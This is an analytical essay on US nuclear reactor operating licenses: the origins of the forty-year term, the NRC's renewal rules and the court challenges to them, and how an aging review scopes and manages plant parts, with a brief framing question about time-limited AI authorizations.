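# Time-Limited Reactor Licenses and Their Renewal, and Whether AI Authorizations Should Expire

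## Reactor licenses and the forty-year limit

Each nuclear power reactor in the United States runs under its own fixed-term operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. A first license lasts at most forty years. The owner may apply to renew it, and each renewal so far has added at most twenty years, extending licenses from forty years to sixty and in some cases from sixty to eighty. The law does not limit the number of renewals. By February 2018, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview*, the agency had renewed the licenses of 89 reactors, and 47 of them had entered the "period of extended operation," the years past the end of the old license.

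A reactor license has an end date fixed decades ahead, even though the NRC inspects the plant throughout the term and can order changes or a shutdown at any time. Anyone designing a permit for another hazardous technology, including artificial intelligence, has to decide whether to copy that arrangement.

### What a license permits

Before the Commission (the NRC's appointed members, as distinct from its staff) issues a first operating license, it must make a broad set of findings. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991), the rule that first set standards for renewal, lists them. The Commission must find that the builder has finished the plant and that the owner is technically qualified, meets the rules on financial protection against accidents, and will run the plant as the application, the regulations and the Atomic Energy Act require. It must also find that operation will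 pose no undue risk to public health and safety and will not be "inimical" to the common defense and security. Together these findings form a single judgment, made at one time, about the plant's design, construction and planned operation.

The plant's obligations change over time. The NRC calls them, taken together, the current licensing basis. *Additional Information on Orientation*, an NRC web page about the renewal program, defines this as the NRC requirements that apply to the plant plus the owner's written commitments, including every modification and addition made over the life of the license. A new regulation, an order, or a promise the owner makes in answer to an NRC letter can change it. Owners can also change it by altering the plant, which they may do without asking the NRC first if the alteration meets certain conditions. Otherwise they have to apply for a license amendment. They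 also update the plant's safety analysis report, the main document describing its design and how it copes with accidents, to reflect these changes. Two reactors of the same design and age can therefore have rather different licensing bases after thirty years.

### The wording of section 103(c)

The forty-year cap comes from section 103(c) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law that ended the government's monopoly over civilian nuclear energy. The Commission issues each commercial license "for a specified period" that depends on the type of activity, "but not exceeding forty years", and the license "may be renewed upon the expiration of such period". The current text, reproduced on the legal website OpenJurist, counts the forty years "from the authorization to commence operations", a phrase Congress added later.

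The Act contains little else on the subject. In 1989, when the industry was starting to plan for renewal, Congress's auditors at the GAO (then the General Accounting Office) pointed out that the Act gives no criteria for judging a request to run a plant past forty years. The Act also does not guarantee a full forty-year term. Under the NRC's *Continuation of license*, the regulation that implements the cap, the Commission grants the term the owner requests, or the plant's estimated useful life if it finds that to be shorter.

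The NRC has read the cap strictly. While it was writing the 1991 rule, one commenter argued that the Act only forbids *issuing* a license for more than forty years, so the agency could amend the end date afterwards. The NRC replied that on this reading it could issue a forty-year license and amend it to a hundred years the next day. It also rejected the idea that Congress had only wanted to rule out perpetual licenses, because the words "for a specified period" would have done that without a forty-year limit.

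### Where the forty years came from

The NRC has said for decades that the forty-year limit came from economic and antitrust considerations, not safety. In its longest explanation, in the 1991 rule, the NRC described the limit as a compromise. The Justice Department and the rural electric cooperatives, which are customer-owned utilities, wanted a twenty-year cap on antitrust grounds. The private utilities wanted a longer term to be sure of recovering a plant's full cost from customers before its license expired.

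The NRC cites as evidence testimony from hearings that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held from May 10 to June 18, 1954. The printed record, the Atomic Energy Joint Committee's *S. 3323 and H. R. 8862, to amend Atomic energy act* (1954), runs to 1,157 pages. The NRC points to passages from J. Lee Rankin, an assistant attorney general; Jerry Voorhis of the Cooperative League; Clyde Ellis of the rural cooperatives' association; and E. H. Dixon, who spoke for the private utilities' Edison Electric Institute. It also cites an exchange with Representative Chet Holifield, a committee member.

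This is decent evidence that people in 1954 fought over the license term as a question of money and market power. It fits with how the Department of Justice (1957), under Attorney General Herbert Brownell, later described the whole Act, as "an effective compromise" between close government control and free markets. A cooperative that feared private utilities would monopolize the new technology also had an obvious reason to want licenses to expire sooner. But the witnesses' requests don't explain why Congress chose forty years, and none of the passages the NRC cites is a committee report that explains the choice.

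The agency's other accounts vary in emphasis. The NRC's orientation page traces the scheme to the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licenses for several years and could renew them if they kept to their charters. It says forty years was the time customers typically took to pay off a power plant, and it doesn't mention antitrust. *Regulatory review*, an article in the trade magazine *Electric Perspectives*, also gives the amortization period as the reason. These explanations are compatible. The radio precedent would explain why Congress wanted a fixed term with renewal, though hardly one as long as forty years, and amortization would explain the length. The NRC names radio as the model, although hydroelectric dams might seem a closer precedent, since federal law already licensed them for up to fifty years and public power advocates had long cared about who held those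 licenses.

The weaker part of the official account is its flat denial that safety played any role, which rests mostly on a lack of evidence that it did. The NRC does have one argument from the structure of the law. Until 1970 the government licensed power reactors as research and development facilities under section 104(b), because the Atomic Energy Commission had never made the formal finding of "practical value" that a commercial license then required. Section 104(b) sets no limit on the term, so the forty years on those early licenses was agency practice. If Congress had thought reactors became dangerous at forty years, it would have been odd to cap one class of license and not the other, since the plants did not differ in safety. The argument is good but perhaps not decisive, because Congress may not have expected an experimental plant to last forty years.

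In the same 1991 rule, the agency also used the economic origin of the forty-year limit as a ground for holding that the Act does not require as wide a review at renewal as at first licensing. The agency's account of that origin deserves some checking, because the agency wrote it thirty-seven years after the event and used it to support its own position.

Ivan Selin, an engineer who chaired the NRC in the early 1990s, gave a less tidy explanation in the Associated Press' *NRC and industry rewrite nuke history* (2011). He said Congress picked a period so long that "nobody in his right mind would want to operate a nuclear plant" past the end of it. Selin did not witness the 1954 debate, and his remark was offhand. Still, it suggests that people in 1954 may have thought forty years was longer than a plant would be worth running, a possibility the amortization story leaves out. If so, they had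 little reason to think about what a renewal should examine.

### Parts designed for forty years

The Associated Press investigation disputed the official history and concluded, citing documents, that reactors "were made to last only 40 years". In 1982 D. Clark Gibbs, who chaired an industry committee on licensing and safety, wrote to the NRC that most plants "are designed for a duty cycle which corresponds to a 40-year life". A duty cycle is the number of heat-ups, shutdowns and pressure changes that a part must withstand. In 1985 an official of Illinois Power told the agency that the safety margins at the company's Clinton plant were all based on a forty-year design life. Richard Lahey, who had helped design reactors at General Electric in the early 1970s, called the claim that reactors had no particular life span "a fabrication".

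None of this shows why Congress chose forty years. The letters that the Associated Press found date from the 1980s and concern what engineers did, and engineers who knew that a license would last forty years had good reason to design for forty. In 1991 the NRC acknowledged that "many" systems, structures and components had been designed for a forty-year life, with allowance for fatigue, corrosion and other environmental effects over that time. Its later overview page says only that, because of the term Congress selected, "some" structures and components "may have been engineered" for forty years of service. The letters fit the 1991 wording better.

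The forty-year limit probably began in an argument about finance, but it became an assumption in the engineering. For many parts, nobody had yet done the calculations for longer use, and somebody has to do them before a plant runs past forty years. This doesn't mean that a pipe will fail in its forty-first year.

### Oversight during the term

The NRC has several controls besides the license's expiration date. The Atomic Energy Act (Congress, 1954) has separate sections on revoking and modifying licenses, both of which can be used before a term ends. It also has a section on antitrust, supposedly one of the two reasons for the forty-year limit.

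The NRC oversees reactors daily. By 1991 it had stationed a federal employee, called a resident inspector, at each reactor site. Owners must notify the agency promptly of significant events and follow up with written reports, which its staff screen every day. If an event at one plant looks relevant to others, the staff write to all of them, sometimes demanding a written reply. If an owner's response falls short, the NRC may issue an order. The agency also reviews older designs without waiting for licenses to expire. In 1977 it began the Systematic Evaluation Program, which reviewed ten of the oldest plants on about ninety safety topics and found 27 on which the plants generally needed corrective action.

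In 2000 the NRC reorganized its inspections into the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC gives each inspection finding a color, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. It also gives colors to statistics that the owner reports, such as the rate of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC inspects plants with worse colors more, and it can order the worst performers to shut down. Every plant gets a baseline set of inspections whatever its colors, and the NRC has added the management of aging to that set.

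The backfit rule limits the NRC's ability to impose new or changed requirements, called backfits, on plants it has already licensed. The agency ordinarily has to show that a backfit would bring "a substantial increase" in protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The Associated Press presents the rule as an exemption that lets old plants avoid modern standards. That is true of improvements beyond the required minimum, but it leaves out the exceptions. The NRC can act without weighing the cost when the public would otherwise lack adequate protection, which is the basic standard of the Act, or when a plant has fallen out of compliance.

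A license's expiry date can affect whether a safety upgrade passes the cost test. An upgrade usually costs a fixed sum once, while the risk it removes adds up over every later year of operation, so the same upgrade can fail the test at a plant with ten years left and pass it at a plant with thirty. The NRC's own review found that this had made little difference. By October 1990 the agency had resolved 249 safety issues common to many plants, 139 of them without a new requirement. It screened those 139 again, assuming twenty more years of operation, and only three seemed worth reopening. The answer stayed the same for two of them, and the third was already back under review for other reasons.

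Few plants closed because their licenses expired. According to the NRC, no operating license expired until 2009, fifty-five years after the Act. Plants that closed earlier did so for other reasons. In *Aging Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment counted six that had shut since 1989, all well before their licenses were due to expire. A local referendum closed Rancho Seco in California, and leaking steam generator tubes hastened the closure of Trojan in Oregon.

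One of the six is a counterexample. Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, had run for thirty years and was preparing to be one of the first plants to seek renewal. While NRC staff were reviewing those preparations, they questioned how brittle the reactor vessel had become with age. The owner took the plant offline in October 1991. It estimated that satisfying the NRC about the vessel would cost at least $23 million, and cheaper power was plentiful in New England, so it retired the plant a few months later. A brittle vessel is as dangerous in year thirty as in year forty-one, so in principle ordinary inspections should have prompted the question, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the renewal work prompted it. This is a single case, and poor economics contributed to the closure.

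Oversight continues throughout a reactor's license, but an expiry date may still be useful because it changes who has to make the case. During the term, the NRC must justify most new requirements under the backfit rule, whereas at the end the owner must apply for renewal. The value of this shift depends on what the NRC then reviews, and it has limited the safety review for renewal almost entirely to aging. The NRC has decided that some smaller reactors don't need an expiry date, and since January 29, 2025, it has issued licenses with no fixed term for most research and other non-power reactors. Section 103(c) prevents it from doing the same for commercial power plants. The NRC's *Duration of operating licenses*, part of the newer Part 53 licensing rules, keeps the limit at forty years.

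## How renewal came to be a review of aging

The Atomic Energy Act allows renewal but sets no test for it, so the NRC had to decide what a renewal review should examine. The agency began studying how reactors age in 1982, adopted a renewal rule in December 1991, and rewrote the rule in May 1995 before any owner had applied under it. Both versions limited the safety review almost entirely to aging, and the 1995 version covered fewer parts of the plant.

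### From aging research to the 1991 rule

In 1982 NRC staff held a workshop on plant aging in Bethesda, Maryland, and in 1985 they published their first full research plan on the subject. By then utilities were interested in running plants past forty years, so a staff group studied aging and life extension together. In May 1987 the group reported that owners could readily manage many kinds of aging, which therefore need not rule out longer operation, provided that owners carried out the necessary monitoring, maintenance, repair and replacement during the extra years. The short history on the NRC's website, *Reactor License Renewal Regulations*, repeats the conclusion but omits the condition. The omission matters because a renewal review of aging exists largely to check that condition.

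In November 1986 the NRC asked the public 21 questions about life extension, including how long an extension might last and which safety requirements should apply. It received 58 written replies. In August 1988 it announced that it would write a rule without first issuing a policy statement, and it asked for comment on three possible standards. It could hold a plant to its existing licensing basis, add new reviews in the areas most important to safety, or require the plant to meet the standards for new plants at the time of the application.

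Plant owners wanted to know early what renewal would require. As the NRC recounted in the 1991 rule, they said they would need ten to fifteen years to plan and build replacement plants, and could not tell whether renewal would be economical until they knew the requirements. Owners also supplied much of the comment. No public interest group submitted comments at the November 1989 workshop on the technical issues. The draft rule of July 1990 drew a wider range of responses. Of the 197 letters, 83 came from the nuclear industry, and 17 public interest groups also responded.

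### The two principles

The Commission chose to keep the existing licensing basis and add a review of aging, and it justified the choice with two principles. The first is that the NRC's regular oversight already ensures that every operating plant's licensing basis provides an acceptable level of safety, except for aging specific to the extra years and "possibly some few other issues" that matter only in those years. The second is that the plant's licensing basis carries over into the renewed term and binds the owner as fully as before.

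The NRC's argument in 1991 went roughly like this:

1. When the Commission first licensed the plant, it found that the design, construction and planned operation met its requirements and adequately protected the public.
2. Since then the NRC has inspected the plant, studied operating experience and changed the licensing basis when new information called for it. The licensing basis therefore still provides an acceptable level of safety.
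3. The oversight and the licensing basis both continue after renewal.
4. Any problem that matters before the old license expires, as well as after, needs attention now. Waiting for renewal could endanger the public, and it would make the NRC's scrutiny of present safety depend on whether the owner happened to want a longer license.
5. Reviewing the same problems again at renewal would waste the agency's resources.
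6. This leaves problems that matter mainly in the extra years. Aging is probably the only one common to all plants, so the renewal review should examine aging.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. If oversight misses problems, a second look at renewal does not duplicate anything. Step 4 cannot make up for a failure of step 2, because it is a reason to fix a problem as soon as someone finds it, and a wide review at renewal might be how someone finds it. Step 4 does show a problem with linking a wide review to renewal, since an owner who never applied would escape it. But the natural remedy would be to review every plant on a schedule.

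The Commission conceded that it could not call its regulation "perfect" or assume that every plant always complied, but it claimed that a full review against current requirements would not add significantly to safety. In the draft rule, it had gone further and proposed to write into the regulations a general finding that all plants still met the standard of adequate protection. It dropped that finding from the final rule and described the same idea as its "belief."

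The Commission also decided that it could renew a license without finding that the plant complied with its licensing basis. It pointed to the owner's testing programs and to NRC inspections, which check samples of the work at a plant, and it noted that an approaching expiry date doesn't cause violations. That last point is true, but renewing without a compliance finding adds the assumption that the plant meets its requirements. Step 2 concerns only whether those requirements are good enough.

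As examples of inadequate licensing bases, critics cited power oscillations in boiling-water reactors, doubtful tests of motor-operated valves, possible accidents during shutdown, and flooding through floor drains. The NRC replied that its own inspections and oversight had identified all of these problems, which showed that its process worked. The agency had issued rules or letters on several of them, which gives the reply some support, but the examples can't show how many other problems it had missed.

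The Systematic Evaluation Program is better evidence, because it was a deliberate, wide re-examination of old plants and found a good deal that ordinary oversight had left alone. The NRC expected the program's 27 topics for corrective action to apply to other plants of that era as well. By 1991, fourteen years after the program began, the agency had fully resolved four of them and judged one too minor to pursue. It had moved the other 22 into its regular process for ranking safety issues, after deciding that none required immediate action or needed attention in a renewal application.

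### Trouble with the word "unique"

The 1991 rule required applicants to look for "age-related degradation unique to license renewal." Degradation met this definition if it occurred only in the period of extended operation, or if its effects in that period would differ in character or size from its earlier effects. A third, broad condition covered any degradation whose effects the owner had not explicitly evaluated for the extra years to the NRC's satisfaction.

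The NRC then tried the rule out. The Department of Energy was funding two lead applications, for Yankee Rowe and for Monticello, a Minnesota plant owned by Northern States Power. The NRC staff worked with the lead owners, drafted guidance and reviewed technical reports from the industry. They found that much of the aging they were supposed to classify as "unique" or ordinary was already happening, and that owners were already managing it. It was also unclear whether a part still counted as subject to "unique" degradation if an existing maintenance program managed it. Taylor (1994), the NRC's executive director for operations, told the Commission in *Proposed Amendment to the Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal Rule* that nobody had identified a new kind of aging that occurs only in the extra years.

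The industry pressed for changes. In November 1992 the law firm Shaw, Pittman, Potts and Trowbridge sent the NRC a paper that gave Northern States Power's view of the process and recommended specific ways to make it more workable. The NRC staff held a senior management review late that year. In June 1993 the Commission declared that a "predictable and stable" process was essential, so that owners could decide about renewal without worrying about what the regulator might ask for. It told the staff to hold a public workshop and to examine how far renewal could rely on the maintenance rule, a 1991 regulation requiring owners to monitor whether their maintenance keeps important equipment working.

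More than 180 people attended the workshop in Bethesda on September 30, 1993. The staff recommended an amendment that December, and the Commission agreed in February 1994. According to Taylor, the Commission still supported the concept of aging unique to renewal but saw no reason to include the term in the rule. The draft amendment drew 42 responses, including 27 from plant owners, who all endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The Commission published the final version, *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions*, on May 8, 1995.

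### What changed in 1995

| | 1991 rule | 1995 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aging under review | Degradation "unique to license renewal" | Effects of aging during the period of extended operation |
| What the applicant must identify | Aging mechanisms as well as their effects | Effects only |
| Equipment in the initial scope | Safety-related equipment; other equipment whose failure could defeat it; equipment needed to meet certain safety regulations; equipment with operating limits in the technical specifications | The same list without the technical-specification category |
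| Parts that then get an aging review | Any part in scope with "unique" degradation | Only passive parts that the owner does not replace on a schedule |
| Calculations that assumed a fixed life | Part of the plant assessment | A separate evaluation |
| Exemptions from regulations | Applicant reviews all of them | Applicant reviews those that rest on a time-limited calculation |
| Later changes to aging programs | A special control process | No special process |

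The NRC shifted its focus from aging mechanisms to their effects mostly for practical reasons. It feared that a search for every mechanism "could constitute an open-ended research project" without making any part more reliable. If a pipe wall is thinning, safety depends on someone measuring and repairing it in time, whatever process is removing the metal. The Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety objected that an owner cannot manage effects without some understanding of their causes, and that engineers did not yet understand some mechanisms well. The Commission partly agreed, and answered that the owner should look for the cause after monitoring had found the degradation. This works when damage grows slowly in a place that someone inspects, but less well for a mechanism that nobody expects, because owners need to know about mechanisms to decide where to look.

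The NRC's *Andrew J. Spano; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2006) gives the fullest explanation of the engineering basis for excluding active parts. Operators can directly test what an active part does by measuring a pump's flow or the time a valve takes to close, so routine tests reveal a decline. Engineers cannot test a pipe's strength as directly, so they have to infer it from the thickness of the wall and the condition of the supports. Even within a single pump, the aging review covers the casing, which holds pressure, but not the moving internals.

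The NRC could not rely on the maintenance rule for passive parts either. The rule let owners class these parts as inherently reliable, and the NRC recognized that owners might then inspect them little or not at all. The NRC therefore rejected a suggestion to limit the review to the few calculations that had assumed forty years of use.

Technical specifications are the part of a license that sets operating limits, including which equipment must be working while the reactor runs. The 1991 rule initially included all equipment with such a limit, along with its supporting equipment, even weather instruments, earthquake monitors and other equipment with little direct bearing on public safety. The NRC was also encouraging owners to shorten their specifications, and experience suggested that they could delete about 40 percent of the limits and related tests. The scope of renewal would therefore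 have depended partly on whether an owner had already shortened its specifications. Dropping the category probably did little to reduce safety, since the equipment that only this category brought in was not safety-related and could not disable safety-related equipment.

The Commission narrowed the review less than it could have. Taylor's draft would have excluded passive parts that had a backup, on the ground that existing programs would deal with their aging, but the final rule kept those parts in. The final rule removed the technical-specification category, which the draft would have kept in trimmed form.

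The NRC took more of a risk in relying on the maintenance rule for everything else. The Commission had adopted that rule in July 1991, partly because its inspectors had found that owners commonly failed to identify the root causes of equipment failures, so the same failures recurred, and did not track trends in equipment performance. Owners did not have to comply until July 10, 1996, fourteen months after the renewal amendment that relied on the rule. One commenter objected that uncertainty about the maintenance rule would carry over into renewal. The NRC answered that the rule built largely on existing maintenance programs, that the staff had accepted the industry's guidance for complying with it, and that inspectors would check the results. These were reasonable grounds for expecting the rule to work, but in 1995 nobody could yet show that it did.

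### Public Citizen's objection

The consumer group Public Citizen told the NRC that deleting the "unique" test altered the "original premise" of the rule, and that no new "realization about reactor aging and safety" had prompted the change. The NRC disagreed, saying it now better understood that aging is continuous and that its effects have no technical link to the length of a license. It said its aim was still to make sure that owners manage the effects of aging in the extra years.

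Public Citizen seems to have been largely right about what prompted the change. The Commission had already written in the first rule, in 1991, that aging is gradual. Between 1991 and 1995 it learned mainly how hard the rule was to apply and how much owners were already doing. The push for revision came from the industry and from the Commission's wish for predictability. But the objection doesn't show that the change was unsafe. The old test was poor, and for passive parts the new rule is in one way stricter, because an owner can no longer keep a corroding pipe out of the review by arguing that the corrosion is nothing new.

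The Commission's reply raises a problem for its own first principle. If aging is unrelated to the license term, then by the NRC's reasoning in step 4, owners should look for weakening passive parts now. The Commission rejected one commenter's proposal for such a review, which would have had all operating reactors begin the aging analyses when the maintenance rule took effect. It makes sense to revisit calculations that assumed forty years at the end of the forty years, but the case for waiting until then to review vessels, pipes and walls is much weaker.

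### The petitions for new-plant standards

In 2005 two local officials asked the NRC to reconsider the strictest of its 1988 options. Andrew Spano was the county executive of Westchester County, New York, where the two Indian Point reactors then operated. Joseph Scarpelli was the mayor of Brick Township, New Jersey, about eighteen miles from the Oyster Creek reactor. They filed nearly identical petitions in May and July (PRM-54-02 and PRM-54-03), asking the NRC to renew a license only if a completely new review showed that the plant met all the criteria for an initial operating license. The review would cover population, siting, evacuation and security.

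Scarpelli and Spano both asked whether the NRC would license a new plant on the same site today. Ocean County, home to Oyster Creek, had 208,470 residents in 1970 and 510,916 in 2000, and Scarpelli argued that its roads had not kept up. Spano pointed out that three of the four counties around Indian Point had not certified the evacuation plan. The NRC received 25 letters about the petitions, 16 in favor and 9 against. Most of the opposing letters came from the industry, which mainly argued that the petitions would duplicate existing oversight and that they gave no reason to think the Commission had been wrong in 1991.

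The NRC denied both petitions on December 2, 2006. It held that the Commission had already considered and rejected new-plant standards, that other regulations and continuing oversight covered most of the issues, that some issues lay outside its authority, and that the petitioners had brought no new information. It cited evacuation exercises held every two years and regular updates of the evacuation plans. On siting, it cited a 1996 rule under which population limits apply only to choosing sites for new plants, and a dense population does not automatically disqualify even those sites. It said that it had issued more than 35 advisories, orders and other security notices since the attacks of September 11, 2001. It relied on a separate general finding that plants could store spent fuel safely for at least thirty years after their licenses ended. It also said that public opinion and the economics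 of a plant were outside its role.

The NRC's denial goes too far in saying it would be "incorrect to conclude" that any operating reactor is less safe than a newly built one. The agency reasoned that owners had replaced equipment and corrected design flaws, but its first principle supports only the weaker claim that old plants are acceptably safe. It had acknowledged in the 1991 rule that it requires some safety improvements in new designs but not in older plants. If those improvements are effective, a new plant should be safer in at least those respects.

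Spano, his county and two New Jersey environmental groups challenged the denial in court. The Rutgers Environmental Law Clinic's *Brief for Petitioners*, written for the New Jersey groups, makes the fullest case against the NRC's premise. It relied partly on Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor where in March 2002 workers found a pineapple-sized hole that leaking boric acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel lining still held back the coolant. The damage had gone undetected for at least four years despite signs such as acid deposits in the plant's air coolers, which had to be cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 but had seldom needed cleaning before. The NRC had allowed the owner to postpone the inspection that revealed the hole.

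Davis-Besse is strong evidence against any claim that oversight reliably catches serious problems. The NRC mentioned it only once, when summarizing Spano's petition, and did not discuss it. But Davis-Besse gives little support to what the petitions asked for. Workers found the hole in the reactor vessel lid some fifteen years before the plant's first license was due to expire, so a review at the end of the term could easily have come too late. The lid is also a passive part, which the existing renewal review already covers.

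The evidence on evacuation at Indian Point fits the petitioners' case better, because renewal does not cover evacuation. James Lee Witt, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, reviewed the plan for the governor of New York in 2003 and found it inadequate to protect people from radiation. The plant's owner then commissioned a new study of evacuation times from the consultants KLD Associates. For a winter weekday in good weather, the estimate rose from five and a half hours to nine hours and twenty-five minutes. KLD had updated the population figures and allowed for people leaving without being told to and parents collecting their children from school. A single thorough review corrected assumptions that the regular exercises had left in place. The NRC's denial mentioned Witt only when quoting the petition and did not mention the KLD study.

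The Rutgers Environmental Law Clinic also pointed out that in the 1990s the NRC had asked owners to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, fires, floods and other external events, and that about 90 percent of them made or proposed improvements as a result. That suggests that plants under continuing oversight can still have vulnerabilities that a special review will find. The clinic also noted that the backfit rule does not apply to changes imposed at renewal. Renewal is therefore a rare chance to require structural improvements that would be hard to justify during a license term.

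These arguments support an in-depth review at renewal, which is less than the petitions asked for. An owner can correct an evacuation estimate or strengthen a building but cannot move the plant away from the people who have settled around it. If old plants had to meet the standard for new ones, the NRC might have to close a well-run reactor over a requirement it could never meet, even where the remaining risk was small. The NRC had good reasons to reject that standard, but it did not really answer the case for a wider review that would look for problems without holding an old plant to every new requirement.

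The court did not require the NRC to do so either. On September 19, 2008, three Second Circuit judges upheld the denial in *Spano v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a summary order without the force of precedent. The petitioners had argued that the NRC should have let them add information, held a hearing, not relied on other remedies, and considered their new evidence. The judges rejected all four arguments. They noted the Davis-Besse evidence but accepted that the NRC could reasonably treat such matters as part of current oversight. They called their standard of review "highly deferential," with rationality as the main test. The court therefore found the NRC's reasoning permissible but did not decide whether oversight finds what a wider review would find.

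The 1995 scope has survived, although NRC staff tried in 2014 to widen the rules for second renewals. On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of reactor licensing, including renewal. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the proposal would lengthen each renewal from twenty years to forty. In support, the NRC noted that most American reactors are already running past forty years and following approved aging management programs.

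## What an aging review examines, step by step

The NRC's *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses Environmental Review* (2024) describes two independent tracks for reviewing a renewal application. Part 51 of the NRC's regulations governs the environmental track, and Part 54 governs the safety track. On the safety track, the owner starts with everything in the plant, narrows that to the parts whose aging needs special attention, and shows how it will look after each one.

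Suppose a pump draws water from a river and pushes it through a buried steel pipe to cool a plant's emergency equipment.

### Scoping

Section 54.4 brings three groups of equipment into the review. The largest is safety-related equipment. *Reactor License Renewal Safety*, the NRC's online outline of the process, defines this as equipment that, in an accident, keeps the reactor's coolant system intact, shuts the reactor down and keeps it safely shut down, or limits the radiation that reaches people off the site. The pump and the buried pipe are both in this group.

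Section 54.4 also covers other equipment whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working. An ordinary drain line above the pump might qualify if it could fall on the motor in an earthquake. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 54* (2001) warns owners not to copy their equipment lists from the maintenance rule, which leaves out equipment that poses only this kind of earthquake hazard.

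The remaining group is equipment that the owner relies on to comply with five regulations. They deal with:

- fire protection;
- electrical equipment that must survive the heat, steam and radiation of an accident;
- pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water suddenly chills a hot reactor vessel under pressure;
- failure of the control rods to shut the reactor down when they should;
- station blackout, the loss of the plant's alternating-current power.

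For each item in scope, the owner identifies its "intended functions," which are only the functions that brought it into scope. If a pump in scope also supplies water for washing floors, the review does not cover that use.

Plant owners must follow a chain of equipment failures, even through several levels of supporting equipment, if it is already part of the plant's licensing basis. They need not consider a hypothetical chain that is outside the licensing basis and has never happened. This keeps owners from having to trace failures indefinitely, but any gap in the original analysis carries over into the review. In 1995, the NRC rejected suggestions to make the review broader or narrower. The Sierra Club wanted it to cover all equipment that is not safety-related, because an unnoticed failure could cause others. Several other commenters wanted to limit the rule to equipment that could "directly"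 disable a safety function.

The state of Illinois suggested using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and which equipment matters most in preventing them. The NRC declined to use it for scoping because plants' licensing bases rested mostly on fixed engineering criteria and no regulation controlled the quality of each plant's risk assessment. It also held that probabilistic arguments alone could not show that an owner was managing aging adequately. The agency has since partly changed its position. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* sets out a rewrite, proposed in July 2026, that would let applicants use risk-informed alternatives. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the Commission would have a final rule to review around the end of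 2026 or early in 2027.

### Screening

The owner next picks out the parts that are both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its configuration or properties. A relay changes its configuration, a battery changes chemically as it discharges, and a transistor changes state, so all three are active.

In the example, the pump's impeller and motor therefore don't get an aging review, but its casing, its supports and the electrical cable that feeds the motor do. One commenter argued that a failing cable would be obvious at once in normal operation or testing. The NRC replied that heat and radiation make the insulation brittle, that cracked insulation might fail only under accident conditions, and that nobody had an effective way to monitor cables continuously.

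The aging review leaves the motor to the maintenance rule and routine tests. Operators test pump flow and similar measures monthly or quarterly. About every eighteen months, they also simulate a large loss of coolant together with a loss of outside power, and check that the emergency equipment starts in the right order. Under the maintenance rule, the owner must review its monitoring and maintenance at least every two years. The tests give operators many chances to notice a weakening motor, but they could miss a corroded casing, which might break in an earthquake even if the pump had delivered full flow in every test.

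The distinction works less well for equipment that is active but seldom moves. One commenter pointed to hand-operated valves that operators rarely turn, although some emergency procedures depend on them. The NRC answered that the maintenance rule requires either effective preventive maintenance or monitoring of such valves. However, this requirement does not show that owners turn the valves often enough to know that they work.

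A part is long-lived unless the owner replaces it on a fixed schedule or at the end of a tested service life. Replacing a part when it looks worn does not normally exempt it from review, since someone has to notice the wear first. A single replacement doesn't exempt it either, so a section of the buried pipe that the owner replaced in year 35 would still need a review. Having a spare doesn't exempt a passive part, because one earthquake could break two corroded pipes at once.

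Owners may review more parts than the rule requires, so NRC staff use plant drawings and the safety analysis report to look mainly for parts the applicant left out.

### Matching parts to programs

For each remaining part, the owner records what it is made of, what surrounds it, how it could deteriorate, and which program will deal with the deterioration. The same part can need several entries. The entries for the example might look like this:

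| Part | Material and environment | Aging effect | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump casing, inside | Steel in river water | Loss of metal | Inspection, cleaning and water treatment for the cooling system |
| Buried pipe, inside | Steel in river water | Loss of metal | The same cooling-system program |
| Buried pipe, outside | Steel in soil | Loss of metal | Buried-pipe program |
| Motor cable | Insulation exposed to heat | Cracking and loss of insulation | Cable inspection and testing |

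Owners can start from the Generic Aging Lessons Learned report (GALL), an NRC catalogue of common combinations of part, material and environment. For each combination, the NRC lists the expected aging effects and evaluates the programs that plants use to manage them. For some combinations it accepts an existing program as it stands, and for others it calls for a stronger program or a new one. The NRC calls GALL "one acceptable way" to manage aging, so an owner may propose another. A part listed in GALL may still be out of scope at a particular plant.

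NRC staff use an audit to check an applicant's claim that an entry is consistent with the GALL catalogue or with an approach the NRC has already approved. They do a separate technical review of departures from GALL, new aging problems and recalculated lifetime analyses. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of similar parts, and it lets one plant benefit from another's experience. But a mistake in the catalogue could affect every plant that relies on it. The NRC issues interim guidance between editions, which has covered topics such as concrete, fire-protection piping and fuse holders.

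An owner can complete these steps without measuring the present condition of every part. New Jersey's environmental department wanted owners to determine the condition of their equipment at the forty-year point. The NRC agreed that a one-time inspection might be a "logical starting point" for passive parts, but did not require one if the owner could show in some other way that it would manage the aging. For parts like the buried pipe, which nobody may have checked since construction, New Jersey's suggestion seems better.

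### The ten elements of a program

The NRC judges aging management programs against ten elements. For the outside of the buried pipe, a program might meet them as follows:

| Element | What it means for the buried pipe |
|---|---|
| Scope | The program identifies which buried pipes it covers. |
| Preventive actions | The owner maintains the pipe's coating and runs cathodic protection, a small electric current that slows corrosion. |
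| Parameters monitored or inspected | Workers check the coating, the electrical protection and, where the coating has failed, the thickness of the steel. |
| Detection of aging effects | The owner digs up sample lengths of pipe at set intervals, so that it can find damage before the pipe fails. |
| Monitoring and trending | Engineers compare results over time and estimate when the wall will become too thin. |
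| Acceptance criteria | The program sets a minimum wall thickness that still lets the pipe carry its design loads. |
| Corrective actions | The owner repairs or replaces bad sections and looks for the cause. |
| Confirmation process | Someone checks later that the repair worked. |
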